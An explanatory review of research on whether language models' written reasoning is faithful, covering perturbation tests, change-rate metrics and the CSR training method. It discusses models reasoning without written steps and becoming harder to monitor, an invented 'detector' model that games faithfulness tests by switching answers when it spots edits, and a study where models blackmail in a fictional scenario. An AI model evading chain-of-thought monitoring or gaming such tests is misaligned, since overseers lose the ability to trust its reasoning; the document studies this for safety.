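# When Models Pass Edited-Reasoning Tests Without Relying on Their Reasoning

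## Testing a model's reasoning by editing it

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models often answer hard questions better if they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Given the question "what is 5!", a model might write that 5! equals 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 and that this product is 120, then give 120 as its final answer. The answer comes after the steps, but that order alone does not show that the model used them to reach it, since a large model may be able to produce 120 without any working.

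Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness differs from correctness. If a model writes a flawless derivation but gets its answer from something else, such as a hint in the question, the derivation is unfaithful. A derivation can still be faithful when it contains an arithmetic mistake, if that mistake caused the wrong answer.

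The people who oversee AI systems care about this because a model's plans may show up in its chain of thought before it acts on them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued for reading chains of thought for signs of an intent to misbehave, and warned that the opportunity may be fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring a model's chain of thought worked far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs. But overseers can count on the chain of thought to reveal a bad plan only if the model relies on its reasoning steps, meaning that its answer depends on what they say. A model that doesn't rely on its steps can carry out a bad plan without writing it down.

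Models' reliance on their written reasoning is becoming harder to take for granted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, including their need to write down their working. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems with no written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models in the tests reached only problems of about 6 minutes.

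### Four ways to edit a chain of thought

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues proposed changing a model's reasoning steps and observing how its answer responds, to find out what the steps do. Experiments that delete, truncate or corrupt the reasoning are called perturbation tests. The researchers, almost all at the AI company Anthropic, worked mainly with a model of 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its developers had fine-tuned it as a helpful assistant using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer.

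The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections, including algebra word problems (AQuA), logic questions from China's civil service examination (LogiQA) and school science questions (ARC). For each question, the researchers sampled 100 chains of thought and split them into sentences, each counted as a step. The chains averaged four steps, which is short by today's standards. A fixed prompt then asked the model for the single most likely answer.

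In one of the algebra problems, 30% of Huhulians own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to find what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. It multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2%.

In the early answering test, Lanham and colleagues gave the model an empty chain, then the first sentence of its reasoning, then the first two, and so on, asking for a final answer each time. They compared each answer with the one the model gave after the complete chain. If the two already matched when most of the text was missing, the remaining steps were probably post-hoc, meaning they were written after the conclusion had become inevitable. Lanham and colleagues cautioned that post-hoc reasoning might still be faithful and that reasoning that passed the test might not be, though passing left fewer ways for it to be unfaithful.

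**Adding mistakes.** A second model, which had not gone through the fine-tuning, rewrote one sentence of the chain to contain an error. The researchers kept everything before that sentence, replaced it with the mistaken version, deleted the rest and let the original model continue to a new final answer. In the Huhulian problem, the altered sentence put the share of TV owners with four or more sets at 20%. The original model then calculated 20% of 30% as 6% and, since no choice offered 6%, answered 4.67%. The researchers counted a changed answer as evidence that the model was not ignoring its chain of thought.

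The example also shows that a changed answer is only a loose guide to what the model did with the mistake. Lanham and colleagues say the model took the closest available choice to 6%, but 7.2% is slightly closer than 4.67%. If the model had chosen 7.2%, the test would have recorded no change, even though the model had worked the mistake through. On inspection, the researchers judged at least 80% of the mistakes plausible, so up to a fifth may also have given the model nothing sensible to follow.

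The paraphrasing test checks whether a chain of thought helps a model through its wording instead of its meaning, which could happen if punctuation or word choice carried information that a human reader would miss. The researchers had a model reword the first part of each chain without seeing the question, then let the original model finish the chain and measured accuracy. A drop in accuracy would have suggested that the phrasing held hidden information. They reworded only the beginning because the last steps nearly always state the answer, and a paraphrase that included those steps would give the original model the answer.

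**Filler text.** Extra text also gives a model more computation before it answers, which might improve the answer whatever the text contains. To test this, the researchers replaced the whole chain with ellipses, varying the length from zero to that of the longest chain sampled for the question, and again measured accuracy. Higher accuracy than with no chain would have meant that the model could do helpful computation that its written steps did not show.

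### What the edits found in 2023

The first two tests gave very different results from one collection of questions to another. Lanham and colleagues condensed each into an area over a curve. For early answering, let $s(t)$ be the share of samples that already give their eventual answer when the model has received a fraction $t$ of the chain. The score is the area between that curve and the line at 100%:

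$$\text{AOC} = \int_0^1 \bigl(1 - s(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

A score of 0 means truncation never changed the answer, and 0.44 means, roughly, that the answer changed 44% of the time, averaged over the cutting points. The score for added mistakes works the same way, with $t$ as the fraction of the chain before the mistake.

| Question set | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without chain of thought (%) | Accuracy with it (%) |
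|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC (Challenge) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC (Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three lowest-ranked datasets. How often it changed the answer did not closely match how much it improved accuracy. On LogiQA, the chain raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, but LogiQA ranked second on both tests. On HellaSwag, a text-completion task, the chain lowered accuracy, but the answer changed as often as it did on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, where the chain helped.

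Lanham and colleagues suggested that the model relied on its reasoning steps where it could not do the task without them. The accuracy figures are consistent with this: without a chain of thought, the model scored only 28% on AQuA, where guessing among five choices, as in the Huhulian problem, would score 20%.

They then compared models of different sizes using a simpler measure, how often the answer after a full chain matches the answer with no chain. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, larger models also changed their answers less often, and any given model did so less often on easier sums. The trend has persisted. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI links improvements in a base model's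 ability to predict text to better reasoning without written steps, and expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as a result.

The results of the other two tests favoured the chain of thought. Accuracy after paraphrasing stayed close to the original on almost every question set, so hidden information in the wording was an unlikely source of the benefit. Filler text did not improve accuracy on any question set, and long rows of ellipses slightly lowered it on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. Lanham and colleagues thought this might be because such sequences had not appeared in the model's training data. They were already allowing that text might affect a model's output just because it is unusual.

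They considered none of the four tests conclusive. Each was meant to rule out one way the reasoning could be unfaithful, and they had no independent view of the model's internal process to check the results against.

### Using the scores to compare ways of reasoning

Researchers soon began using the tests to choose between methods of getting a model to reason, which makes sense if the scores measure how far the model's answers depend on its reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used the scores to compare such methods on 1,200 questions from four collections, with an assistant model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3.

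They compared an ordinary chain of thought with two methods that break the question into smaller ones. For example, to work out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model would first ask when each band formed, answer 1996 and 2004, and then conclude that The Shins formed first. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes the subquestions and their answers in one continuous text. In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a fresh context, without seeing the original question, and a final prompt combines the answers. They hoped that a model that couldn't see the original question would be less likely to bias its intermediate answers towards a conclusion it already favoured.

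Radhakrishnan and colleagues adapted two of the earlier tests. Their truncation score is again an area over a curve, now on a scale of 0 to 100. For the corruption score, they had the model insert a mistake into a step in a separate context. The model then regenerated everything after that step and answered again. They did this at three randomly chosen steps in each sample and counted how often the final answer changed. They also ran a test that leaves the reasoning unedited and adds a remark to the question in which the user suggests a wrong answer. If accuracy falls and the reasoning never mentions the remark, something outside the written steps has influenced the answer.

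| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Corruption score (% of answers changed) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Factored decomposition did best on every measure except accuracy, and this is the firmer of the paper's findings because different kinds of tests support it. The results for chain-of-thought decomposition, in the middle column, are harder to interpret. Writing the reasoning as subquestions in one text tripled the corruption score but barely changed the truncation score. It also made the model more susceptible to a wrong suggestion that its reasoning never acknowledged. Radhakrishnan and colleagues put the measures on a common scale, averaged them, and judged this method more faithful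 than an ordinary chain of thought. One could equally conclude that a change of format can make answers much easier to change by editing the text, without making the text a fuller account of where the answers come from.

### Sensitivity and reliance

Radhakrishnan and colleagues label their two scores "sensitivity" in the table of results, and when they discuss the same scores they write that the model is "relying" on its reasoning. The two words stand for different things. Sensitivity means that the answer changes when someone edits the reasoning text, for whatever cause. Reliance means that the answer depends on what the steps say. A perturbation test observes sensitivity, and the usual measure of it is the change rate, the share of edited cases in which the final answer differs from the original. With $N$ edited cases, where $a_i$ is the answer after the original reasoning and $a_i'$ the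 answer after the edited reasoning,

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[a_i' \neq a_i\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. The formula does not include the content of the edit or which answer the model switched to.

The argument that a high change rate shows faithfulness has two parts. The first is that the model does not ignore its chain of thought, because if it did, editing the chain would not change the answer. This is sound, apart from some random variation when the model regenerates text. The second infers that because the text affected the answer, the meaning of the steps did too, and that the reasoning therefore reflects how the model works. This assumes that the answer changed because of what the edited step said rather than, for instance, how odd it looked.

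Later work often takes the second step without comment. *CASE* (2026) turns the filler test into a change rate. It replaces the chain of thought with ellipses, counts changed answers over 500 samples, and treats a higher rate as stronger reliance on the chain. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the same edit to single chains and classifies each as faithful if the answer changes and unfaithful otherwise. Lanham and colleagues had called reasoning more faithful when truncating it or adding a mistake changed the answer more often, but they used filler text to test whether accuracy rose.

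Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) try to state this limit formally in *SIFT*. They consider two models that respond identically to edits, one whose reasoning steps drive its answers and one whose steps have no effect on them. Their theorem is that no detector that sees only those responses can tell the two apart. This follows almost directly from how they set up the problem, and it leaves open how often such a pair would occur in practice.

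There was some reason to think that the models of 2023 would rarely pass these tests without relying on their reasoning. Their developers had trained them to give responses that people like, and had not set out to reward them for changing their answers when their reasoning was edited. Lanham and colleagues designed their tests for models like these, which had not trained on the tests. They noted that other kinds of training might produce different results, and hoped that their measures would help others make reasoning more faithful. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models towards self-consistency, says that faithfulness measures, which past work has mostly used for evaluation, can also serve as training objectives. Neither of the 2023 studies tested a model that had been trained on its test score.

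## What can make the answer change

A content edit changes the meaning of a reasoning step in a way that should change the answer. The implied answer is the one you reach by taking the edited step as true and working out the rest. Knowing the implied answer makes it easier to judge why a model's answer changed.

Suppose Mark has 14 buttons, a friend gives him three times as many, and another friend then takes half of what he has. The correct steps are 14 × 3 = 42, 42 + 14 = 56, and 56 ÷ 2 = 28. If an experimenter changes the 56 to 54, the implied answer is 27.

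In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 models on this problem and others from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They gave each model the first few steps of a correct solution, with or without an edit, and let it finish. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini halved the 54 and answered 27, so it was relying on the step. In other trials, models changed their answers without following the edited step.

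### Causes of a changed answer

An answer can change for at least four reasons other than the model following the edited step to its implied answer, and none of them is enough to show that the model relies on the step's content.

A model can detect a mistake in the chain and work the problem out again from the question, redoing even the steps that were right. If the question is difficult for the model, the second attempt may well end in a different answer. The edited step affects the answer only because it looks wrong, so another mistake in the same place could have the same effect. Aravindan and Kejriwal gave Mistral Large a chain in which 40 − 7 came to 89. The model first proposed to review the partial solution and correct any mistakes, then recalculated everything, including two steps that were already correct. The problem was easy enough that it still reached the right total.

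A model may start to doubt its chain even when the edit contains no mistake. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the chains of nine reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They measured the share of the next 20 sentences that expressed doubt about the reasoning so far. This share was about 15% in unedited chains and rose after almost every kind of edit. When they inserted a correct step by another model, one of the reasoning models wrote "Wait" and checked the step before going on.

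Damage elsewhere in the chain can also change how a model handles a step. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) put wrong numbers into chains written by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. In some chains they also randomly replaced ten characters of the earlier text but left the numbers unchanged. All three models recovered from the wrong number more often when the earlier text was damaged, although the damage did not change the chain's logic.

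The models that von Recum and colleagues tested usually got back to the correct answer. But the researchers kept only problems that every model had solved before any editing, which excluded many problems where starting over is likely to change the answer.

Odd text can also lead a model to a wrong answer without the model accepting or rejecting the claim in it. In another of Aravindan and Kejriwal's problems, someone does 30 squats and adds five each day, which makes 45 three days later. After the correct working, they added a line saying that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. A model that accepted this would have answered 4. Ministral 8B instead increased the daily addition itself by five each day and answered 60.

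Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, began models' reasoning with the first tenth of a chain of thought about an unrelated question. They read 30 failures of a 70-billion-parameter model and found that in 28 it had continued the unrelated line of thought. The model was using the inserted text in a way, but that text implied no answer to the question it had to solve. When von Recum and colleagues inserted the opening of an unrelated chain, their models mostly returned to the original question. Those models had already written part of their own solution, which probably helped.

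Even rewording the reasoning can change the answer, and if the paraphrase is faithful, the meaning of the steps can't be the cause. Von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the chain of reasoning written so far. This lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit they tried, though accuracy usually stayed high. The paraphrases removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, often with much shorter chains. Lanham and colleagues had found in 2023 that paraphrasing made almost no difference, but their chains averaged only four sentences.

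If an experimenter deletes part of the chain, the model may lack text it needs. In one problem, Rachel is four years older than Leah and their ages add up to 34. Aravindan and Kejriwal gave Ministral 3B only the first step, 34 − 4 = 30, and then prompted it for the answer. It answered 17, though Rachel is 19. The model evidently needed more working, but the deletion does not show whether it needed the content of the missing steps or just the chance to write more before answering. A deletion also implies no particular answer to compare the new one with. Some models can restore the missing steps themselves, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on another problem, which it answered correctly. Across the 13 models, skipping steps lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on average, but by 15 for Ministral 3B.

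Finally, a model may have learned to give a different answer whenever its reasoning looks edited. Models can detect signs of editing. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), one model cited missing spaces after punctuation as a reason to suspect that the text had been inserted. Unlike a model that distrusts its chain but still aims for the correct answer, a model with this habit switches because training rewarded switching, and it may have had the right answer all along. None of the experiments above rewarded a model for changing its answer under edits, so they illustrate only the other causes.

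### Why an answer can stay the same

An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret. The model may have ignored the edited step and got its answer from somewhere else, such as reasoning it didn't write down. The step may also have been redundant, or the model may have read it, found the mistake and corrected it.

Chains of thought contain a great deal of redundancy. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, took 1,880 correct chains from four reasoning models and cut each one off after its first step, then after its second, and so on, making the model answer each time. If a chain has $N$ steps and the model first gives the correct answer after $k^\star$ of them, its redundancy is

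$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^\star}{N}$$

Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across the eight combinations of four models and two sets of mathematics problems. In six of the eight, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the chains. Deleting a late step from such a chain would leave the answer unchanged even if the model had relied on the early steps.

Zhai and colleagues' measure of redundancy starts at one step, not zero, so it can't distinguish a chain whose first step is sufficient from a question the model can answer with no chain. When they gave the same shortened chains to GPT-4o mini, redundancy was lower, at 31% to 60%. The gap was widest for Qwen3, whose chains for GSM8K problems were 91% redundant when Qwen3 answered and 34% redundant when GPT-4o mini did. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is better at extracting answers from text in its own style. Another possibility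 is that it had already solved many of the problems without writing the solution down.

A model can also restore reasoning that an experimenter removes. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a fictional scenario in which models can blackmail someone. When they removed a sentence from a model's reasoning and let the model continue, the same idea often reappeared later. They counted how many times they had to remove it before it stopped coming back. Sentences that laid out a plan were hard to remove permanently, but doing so changed the model's decision considerably. Removing such a sentence only once could make it look unimportant.

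A model has to read a step to openly correct a mistake in it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash received the same chain as Mistral Large, which included the error 40 − 7 = 89. It called the 89 a typo, replaced it with 33 and reached the correct total. This case would count against reliance in a change rate, just as it would if the model had never read the step.

This could distort comparisons between models. Aravindan and Kejriwal found that an arithmetic mistake in the chain lowered the accuracy of the small Gemma 3 4B from 95% to 39% and that of GPT-5.2 from 99% to 92%, but did not lower that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the larger models' stability comes from catching the mistake, so comparing changed answers could overstate how much more Gemma uses its reasoning than they do.

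A model may have taken a mistake into account even if its output doesn't mention it. Yee and colleagues checked by hand whether models' outputs mentioned the wrong number when the models recovered from it. They compared numbers that were too high by 1 with numbers that were too high by 101. With the larger error, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 made many more silent recoveries, meaning they recovered without mentioning the error. If these two models had ignored the number, its size should not have mattered. GPT-4 made more open corrections and fewer silent ones with the larger error.

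Models may silently recover mainly from mistakes that someone else has inserted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a search for cases in which models silently corrected their own mistakes. The search found only cases in which the model had probably seen the question during training. The two studies used different models and questions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

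### An experiment with three outcomes

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) sorted models' responses to an edit into three outcomes. Their main experiment tested Google's Gemma 2 9B on questions from GSM8K, the exam collection MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They kept 7,691 questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They then changed one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue.

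On GSM8K, the researchers changed a number or an arithmetic operation. On the other two datasets, they inserted false statements, for example by confidently asserting a wrong option or ruling out the right one. This gave 21,238 continuations that they could label. In a silent bypass, the model continues with correct reasoning without mentioning the error. In a self-correction, it points out the error and recovers. In an error propagation, it follows the edited step to a wrong answer.

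| | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error propagation (%) | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Self-correction (%) | 1.6 | 36.3 | 21.7 |
| Silent bypass (%) | 94.5 | 41.5 | 37.4 |
| Accuracy before editing (%) | 86.5 | 74.8 | 57.9 |

Errors propagated more often on the collections that were harder for the model. Jia and Mu conclude that a model's written reasoning starts to affect its answers as a task approaches the limit of what the model can do, which fits Lanham and colleagues' suggestion that models rely on their steps when a task requires them. The type of edit does not explain the pattern. Errors propagated only 6.5% of the time when Jia and Mu used false statements on GSM8K as well, but 64.5% of the time when they changed numbers in BBH's multistep arithmetic problems.

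These errors may not all have come from following the edited step. In practice, Jia and Mu counted any wrong final answer as error propagation. Every original answer was correct, so their propagation rate is just the share of answers that changed. It includes cases where odd text disrupted the model's reasoning, or where the model started over and failed. Those failures should also be more common on harder questions, so the rising rates alone do not show that reliance rises.

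Jia and Mu did look for signs that the model had used the edited text. They measured what fraction of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the edit introduced reappeared in the continuation.

| Question set | Fraction reused after silent bypass | Fraction reused after error propagation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.274 | 0.376 |
| MMLU | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| BBH | 0.008 | 0.017 |

On all three collections, a larger fraction of the new tokens reappeared when the model propagated the error than when it bypassed the edit, which suggests that at least some of the wrong answers came from the edited content. But these are averages, and the differences are small on MMLU and BBH. On GSM8K, more than a quarter of the new tokens reappeared even when the model bypassed the edit, so their reappearance doesn't reliably show that a particular answer came from the edited step.

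On multistep arithmetic, errors propagated 68.1% of the time when Jia and Mu raised a number by 1 and 66.4% of the time when they doubled it. If the model had mainly been reacting to how strange the number looked, doubling it should usually have had more effect, so the similar rates are some further evidence against that explanation. Comparing each wrong answer with the answer implied by the edited number would be a more direct test, but the labels don't include that information.

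Two people checked 500 of the labels. On BBH, they found that 14 of 35 continuations labelled as error propagation by the automatic rule had reached the correct answer. In most of these, the program that extracted the answers had picked up a stray letter "A". In a random sample of 60 continuations, they found propagation rates of 24% on BBH, 15% on MMLU and zero on GSM8K. The order of the three collections is the same as in the table, but the rise is probably less steep.

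The boundary between silent bypass and self-correction is much less reliable. Claude Haiku had judged many of these cases. When Jia and Mu had all 15,336 continuations without error propagation judged again under four sets of instructions, the share labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The two are hard to tell apart in cases like one where the edited step claimed that "not true" is true, and the model worked out the rest with the correct value without comment. It may have ignored the claim or rejected it without saying so.

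The two people agreed on 97.4% of the labels, because they counted a self-correction only when the text showed that the model had seen the error. Their labels matched the published ones in 76% of cases, and most of the differences were published self-corrections that they labeled silent bypasses. Their rule makes the labels consistent, but it doesn't show whether the model took the step into account. Yee and colleagues found that the size of an error affects silent recoveries, which is a reason to think that the model sometimes does.

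The same problem arises with the other models. Llama 3.1 8B showed higher propagation rates than Gemma on all three collections. A small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 had much lower rates on MMLU and BBH, at 2.7% and 16.8%. It may have relied less on its written steps or checked them more carefully. Deciding which requires separating bypass from self-correction, and the boundary between them is weak.

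### A reader and a detector

In an invented example, two models, the reader and the detector, get the same change rate for opposite reasons. Both are asked how many pencils a school has if it starts with 15 and buys 6 boxes of 12. Both write that 6 × 12 = 72 and 72 + 15 = 87, and answer 87. An experimenter then changes the first step to 6 × 12 = 62, deletes everything after it and lets each model continue. The implied answer is now 77.

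The reader adds 15 to 62 and answers 77. The detector has already worked out 87 from the question without using its written steps. It has also learned to give a different answer when its reasoning looks edited, so it answers 90. Any other number except 87 would also have counted as a changed answer.

Now suppose the experimenter makes 100 content edits to each model's reasoning, on 100 different questions, with these invented results:

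| Result | Reader | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the implied answer | 78 | 3 |
| Gives some other new answer | 2 | 77 |
| Keeps the original answer | 20 | 20 |
| Change rate | 80% | 80% |

The detector gives the implied answer three times by coincidence. The unchanged answers may also have different causes. The reader might have corrected 20 of the mistakes, while the detector missed 20 of the edits. In that case the reader's change rate would understate how closely it reads its steps.

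When no one edits the reasoning, the reader still bases its answers on its chain, while the detector's chain doesn't affect its answers. An overseer could therefore count on only the reader's chain to reveal a bad plan.

The follow-through rate is the share of content edits after which a model gives the implied answer. It is 78% for the reader and 3% for the detector. Placebo edits should also distinguish the two. They look just as unusual as content edits but leave the implied answer unchanged, so only the detector should switch answers. By itself, the change rate gives only an upper limit on follow-through. A model that changes 80 answers out of 100 could have followed the edited step in all 80 cases or in none.

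## Training that rewards a changed answer

A developer could train a model to behave like the reader by editing its reasoning during training and rewarding it for giving the answer that the edited reasoning implies. Two methods from 2025, Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization (CSR) and Likelihood-Based Intervention Faithfulness Training (LIFT), use a looser target. Under both, an edit only has to move the model away from its original answer, whichever answer it gives instead. The detector would therefore score well on the main measure of either method.

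### How CSR works

*Counterfactual Sensitivity for Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) starts from the idea that a model should change its answer when someone breaks its reasoning. In one example, Jessie has 20 dollars and buys 4 packs of crayons for 2 dollars each. The model writes that she spent 4 × 2 = 8 dollars and has 20 − 8 = 12 dollars left. An edit changes only the minus sign to a plus, so the last line reads 20 + 8 = 12. If the model uses the new sign and recalculates, it gets the implied answer, 28.

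In each training step, the model writes a chain $T$ and an answer $Y$ to a question $X$. A program then edits the chain to produce $T'$. The model reads the question again with $T'$ in place of $T$, and the training algorithm compares the model's probabilities for the possible answers before and after the edit.

The simplest version of the program picks one operator at random and swaps it for its opposite, such as + for − or "is" for "is not". In the main version, a small neural network called the editor learns which edits to make and can make up to three in a row. On a question that combines facts from two documents, it might replace the name that links them and then adjust a later sentence to match.

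A separate program, the verifier, checks that the original chain was valid and that the edited one is not. For logic problems, it applies the given rules one after another to see whether the conclusion follows. For programming problems, it runs a set of tests, and the edit must make at least one of them fail. If the verifier rejects an edit, the model trains on that example in the ordinary way. The verifier does not work out which answer the edited chain supports.

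Training adjusts the model to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For CSR, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(Y \mid T, X)\,\|\,p(Y \mid T', X)\bigr)$$

The first term is small when the model gives the correct answer after its own, unedited chain. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If $p$ stands for the probabilities before the edit and $q$ for those after it,

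$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero if the edit leaves every probability unchanged. The loss subtracts the divergence, so it falls as the edit moves the probabilities further from their original values. The weight $\lambda$, normally 0.5, sets how much the divergence counts relative to answering correctly. The first term covers only the unedited chain, so only the divergence trains the model's answer after an edit.

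### The loss does not depend on where the answer moves

Suppose that before the edit the model gives 12 a probability of 0.9, and gives 28 and 7 a probability of 0.05 each. After the edit, it gives 28 a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each. The divergence is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.05} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.9} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.05} \approx 2.46$$

If the model instead puts the 0.9 on 7, a number that doesn't follow from anything in the problem, the last two terms swap and the total is again 2.46. The loss therefore falls by the same amount whether the model follows the edited step or gives a meaningless number.

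This tie occurs because 28 and 7 started out equally likely. In practice, 28 might well start higher, since adding instead of subtracting is a common mistake. If 28 starts at 0.08 and 7 at 0.02, moving probability to 28 gives a divergence of 2.39, and moving it to 7 gives 2.56. All else equal, the divergence is larger when probability moves to an answer that started out less likely, so the loss can slightly favour the meaningless answer over the implied one.

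The loss also keeps falling after the answer has changed. If the model in the first example switches its answer to 28 and then lowers the probability of 12 from 0.05 to 0.005, the divergence rises from 2.46 to 4.53, although the answer is still 28. Lowering that probability raises the divergence almost as much as switching answers did.

Other training objectives specify how the answer should change. *SCOTT* (2023) trains a model to give the answer that an altered reasoning chain leads to, and *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) uses a loss that sets the direction of the change.

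CSR does not necessarily teach models to give meaningless answers. For a model that can already add, the easiest way to change its answer may be to read the plus sign and do the sum. The loss does not determine whether a model learns to do this, so the evidence has to come from what trained models do.

The editor earns one point when the verifier accepts an edit, loses 0.05 times the edit's length, and earns 0.1 times the KL divergence, which the model is also trying to increase. The editor therefore earns more from edits that the model already reacts to, although Shihab and colleagues describe the aim as creating challenging edits, which would be ones the model overlooks. If the model began to react to some visible sign of editing, the editor could raise its reward by making more edits with that sign. The reported experiments do not test whether this happens.

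### How far CSR raises the change rate

Shihab and colleagues measured the results with Counterfactual Outcome Sensitivity (COS), the change rate among questions that the model answered correctly before the edit. They tested a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on word problems (GSM8K), questions that combine facts from several documents (HotpotQA), logical deduction (ProofWriter) and short programming tasks (MBPP).

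| Question set | Ordinary fine-tuning, COS (%) | CSR with random swaps, COS (%) | CSR with the editor, COS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 22.4 | 61.2 | 85.1 |
| HotpotQA | 25.1 | 59.8 | 84.6 |
| ProofWriter | 19.8 | 58.3 | 82.3 |
| MBPP | 18.5 | 56.7 | 79.2 |

With the editor, accuracy fell only slightly, from 81.3% to 80.5% on GSM8K and from 78.1% to 77.2% on HotpotQA. COS rose less where operators are harder to define, from 18.3% to only 34.9% when the model had to retrieve passages and answer open-ended questions from them.

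The editor's share of the gain depends partly on its reward for increasing the divergence. When Shihab and colleagues removed that reward, COS fell by 12.2 points on average. On mathematics problems, the editor had learned to make 72% of its edits in the last 30% of the steps, where an error most directly affects the conclusion.

For comparison, Shihab and colleagues also trained the model with a process reward model, which scores whether individual steps are correct and doesn't reward switching answers. COS reached 52.3% on GSM8K, so training a model to write sounder steps seems to make its answers more sensitive to them. COS was more than 30 points higher with CSR, and a habit of switching answers could explain that difference.

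The exact figures warrant some caution. Shihab and colleagues used only single random swaps in the first version of the paper, posted in September 2025, and reported a COS of 88.6% on GSM8K. A revision later that month reported 61.2% for random swaps. The training settings also changed, but a gap of 27 points is large for two tests of much the same method.

### What the additional tests of CSR rule out

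A model could score well by memorising the kinds of edits it trained on. To check, Shihab and colleagues trained a model on swapped arithmetic signs in GSM8K, then tested it on other kinds of edits. It changed its answer in 71.4% of cases when they altered a comparison and in 64.2% when they altered a quantifier, for instance from "all" to "some". With ordinary fine-tuning, the figures were 12.3% and 8.7%. On HotpotQA, a model trained on swapped names also changed most of its answers when the edit altered the order of events or a causal connective.

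Memorised symbols can't explain these results. But a general habit of changing the answer after broken reasoning would also carry over to new edits. Some of these edits leave no definite answer to change to, such as when a girl gives away some of her apples instead of all of them.

CSR's effect carried over less well to new questions than to new edits. After CSR training on GSM8K, the model's COS on SVAMP, a set of simpler arithmetic problems, was 49.3%, compared with 28.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model may need its reasoning steps less on simpler problems, or what it learned may be partly tied to the questions it trained on.

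Shihab and colleagues also foresaw that a model might become oversensitive and change its answer after any edit to its chain. They paraphrased chains for HotpotQA or added distracting material and counted how often the answer stayed the same.

| Edit on HotpotQA | Ordinary fine-tuning, answer unchanged (%) | CSR, answer unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 78.2 | 94.3 |
| Distractor | 71.4 | 91.8 |

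The paper's best safeguard is its test with two kinds of harmless edit. The loss does not reward the model for keeping its answer after a harmless edit, yet after training the model kept its answer more often under both kinds. It had clearly not learned to switch answers whenever the text changed.

The model could still have learned to switch its answer whenever the text contradicts itself. The verifier accepts only edits that break the reasoning, while a good paraphrase is as coherent as the original, so the edits and paraphrases differ in how odd they look as well as in what they mean. A placebo edit to test for this would have to look as wrong as 20 + 8 = 12 without changing the implied answer.

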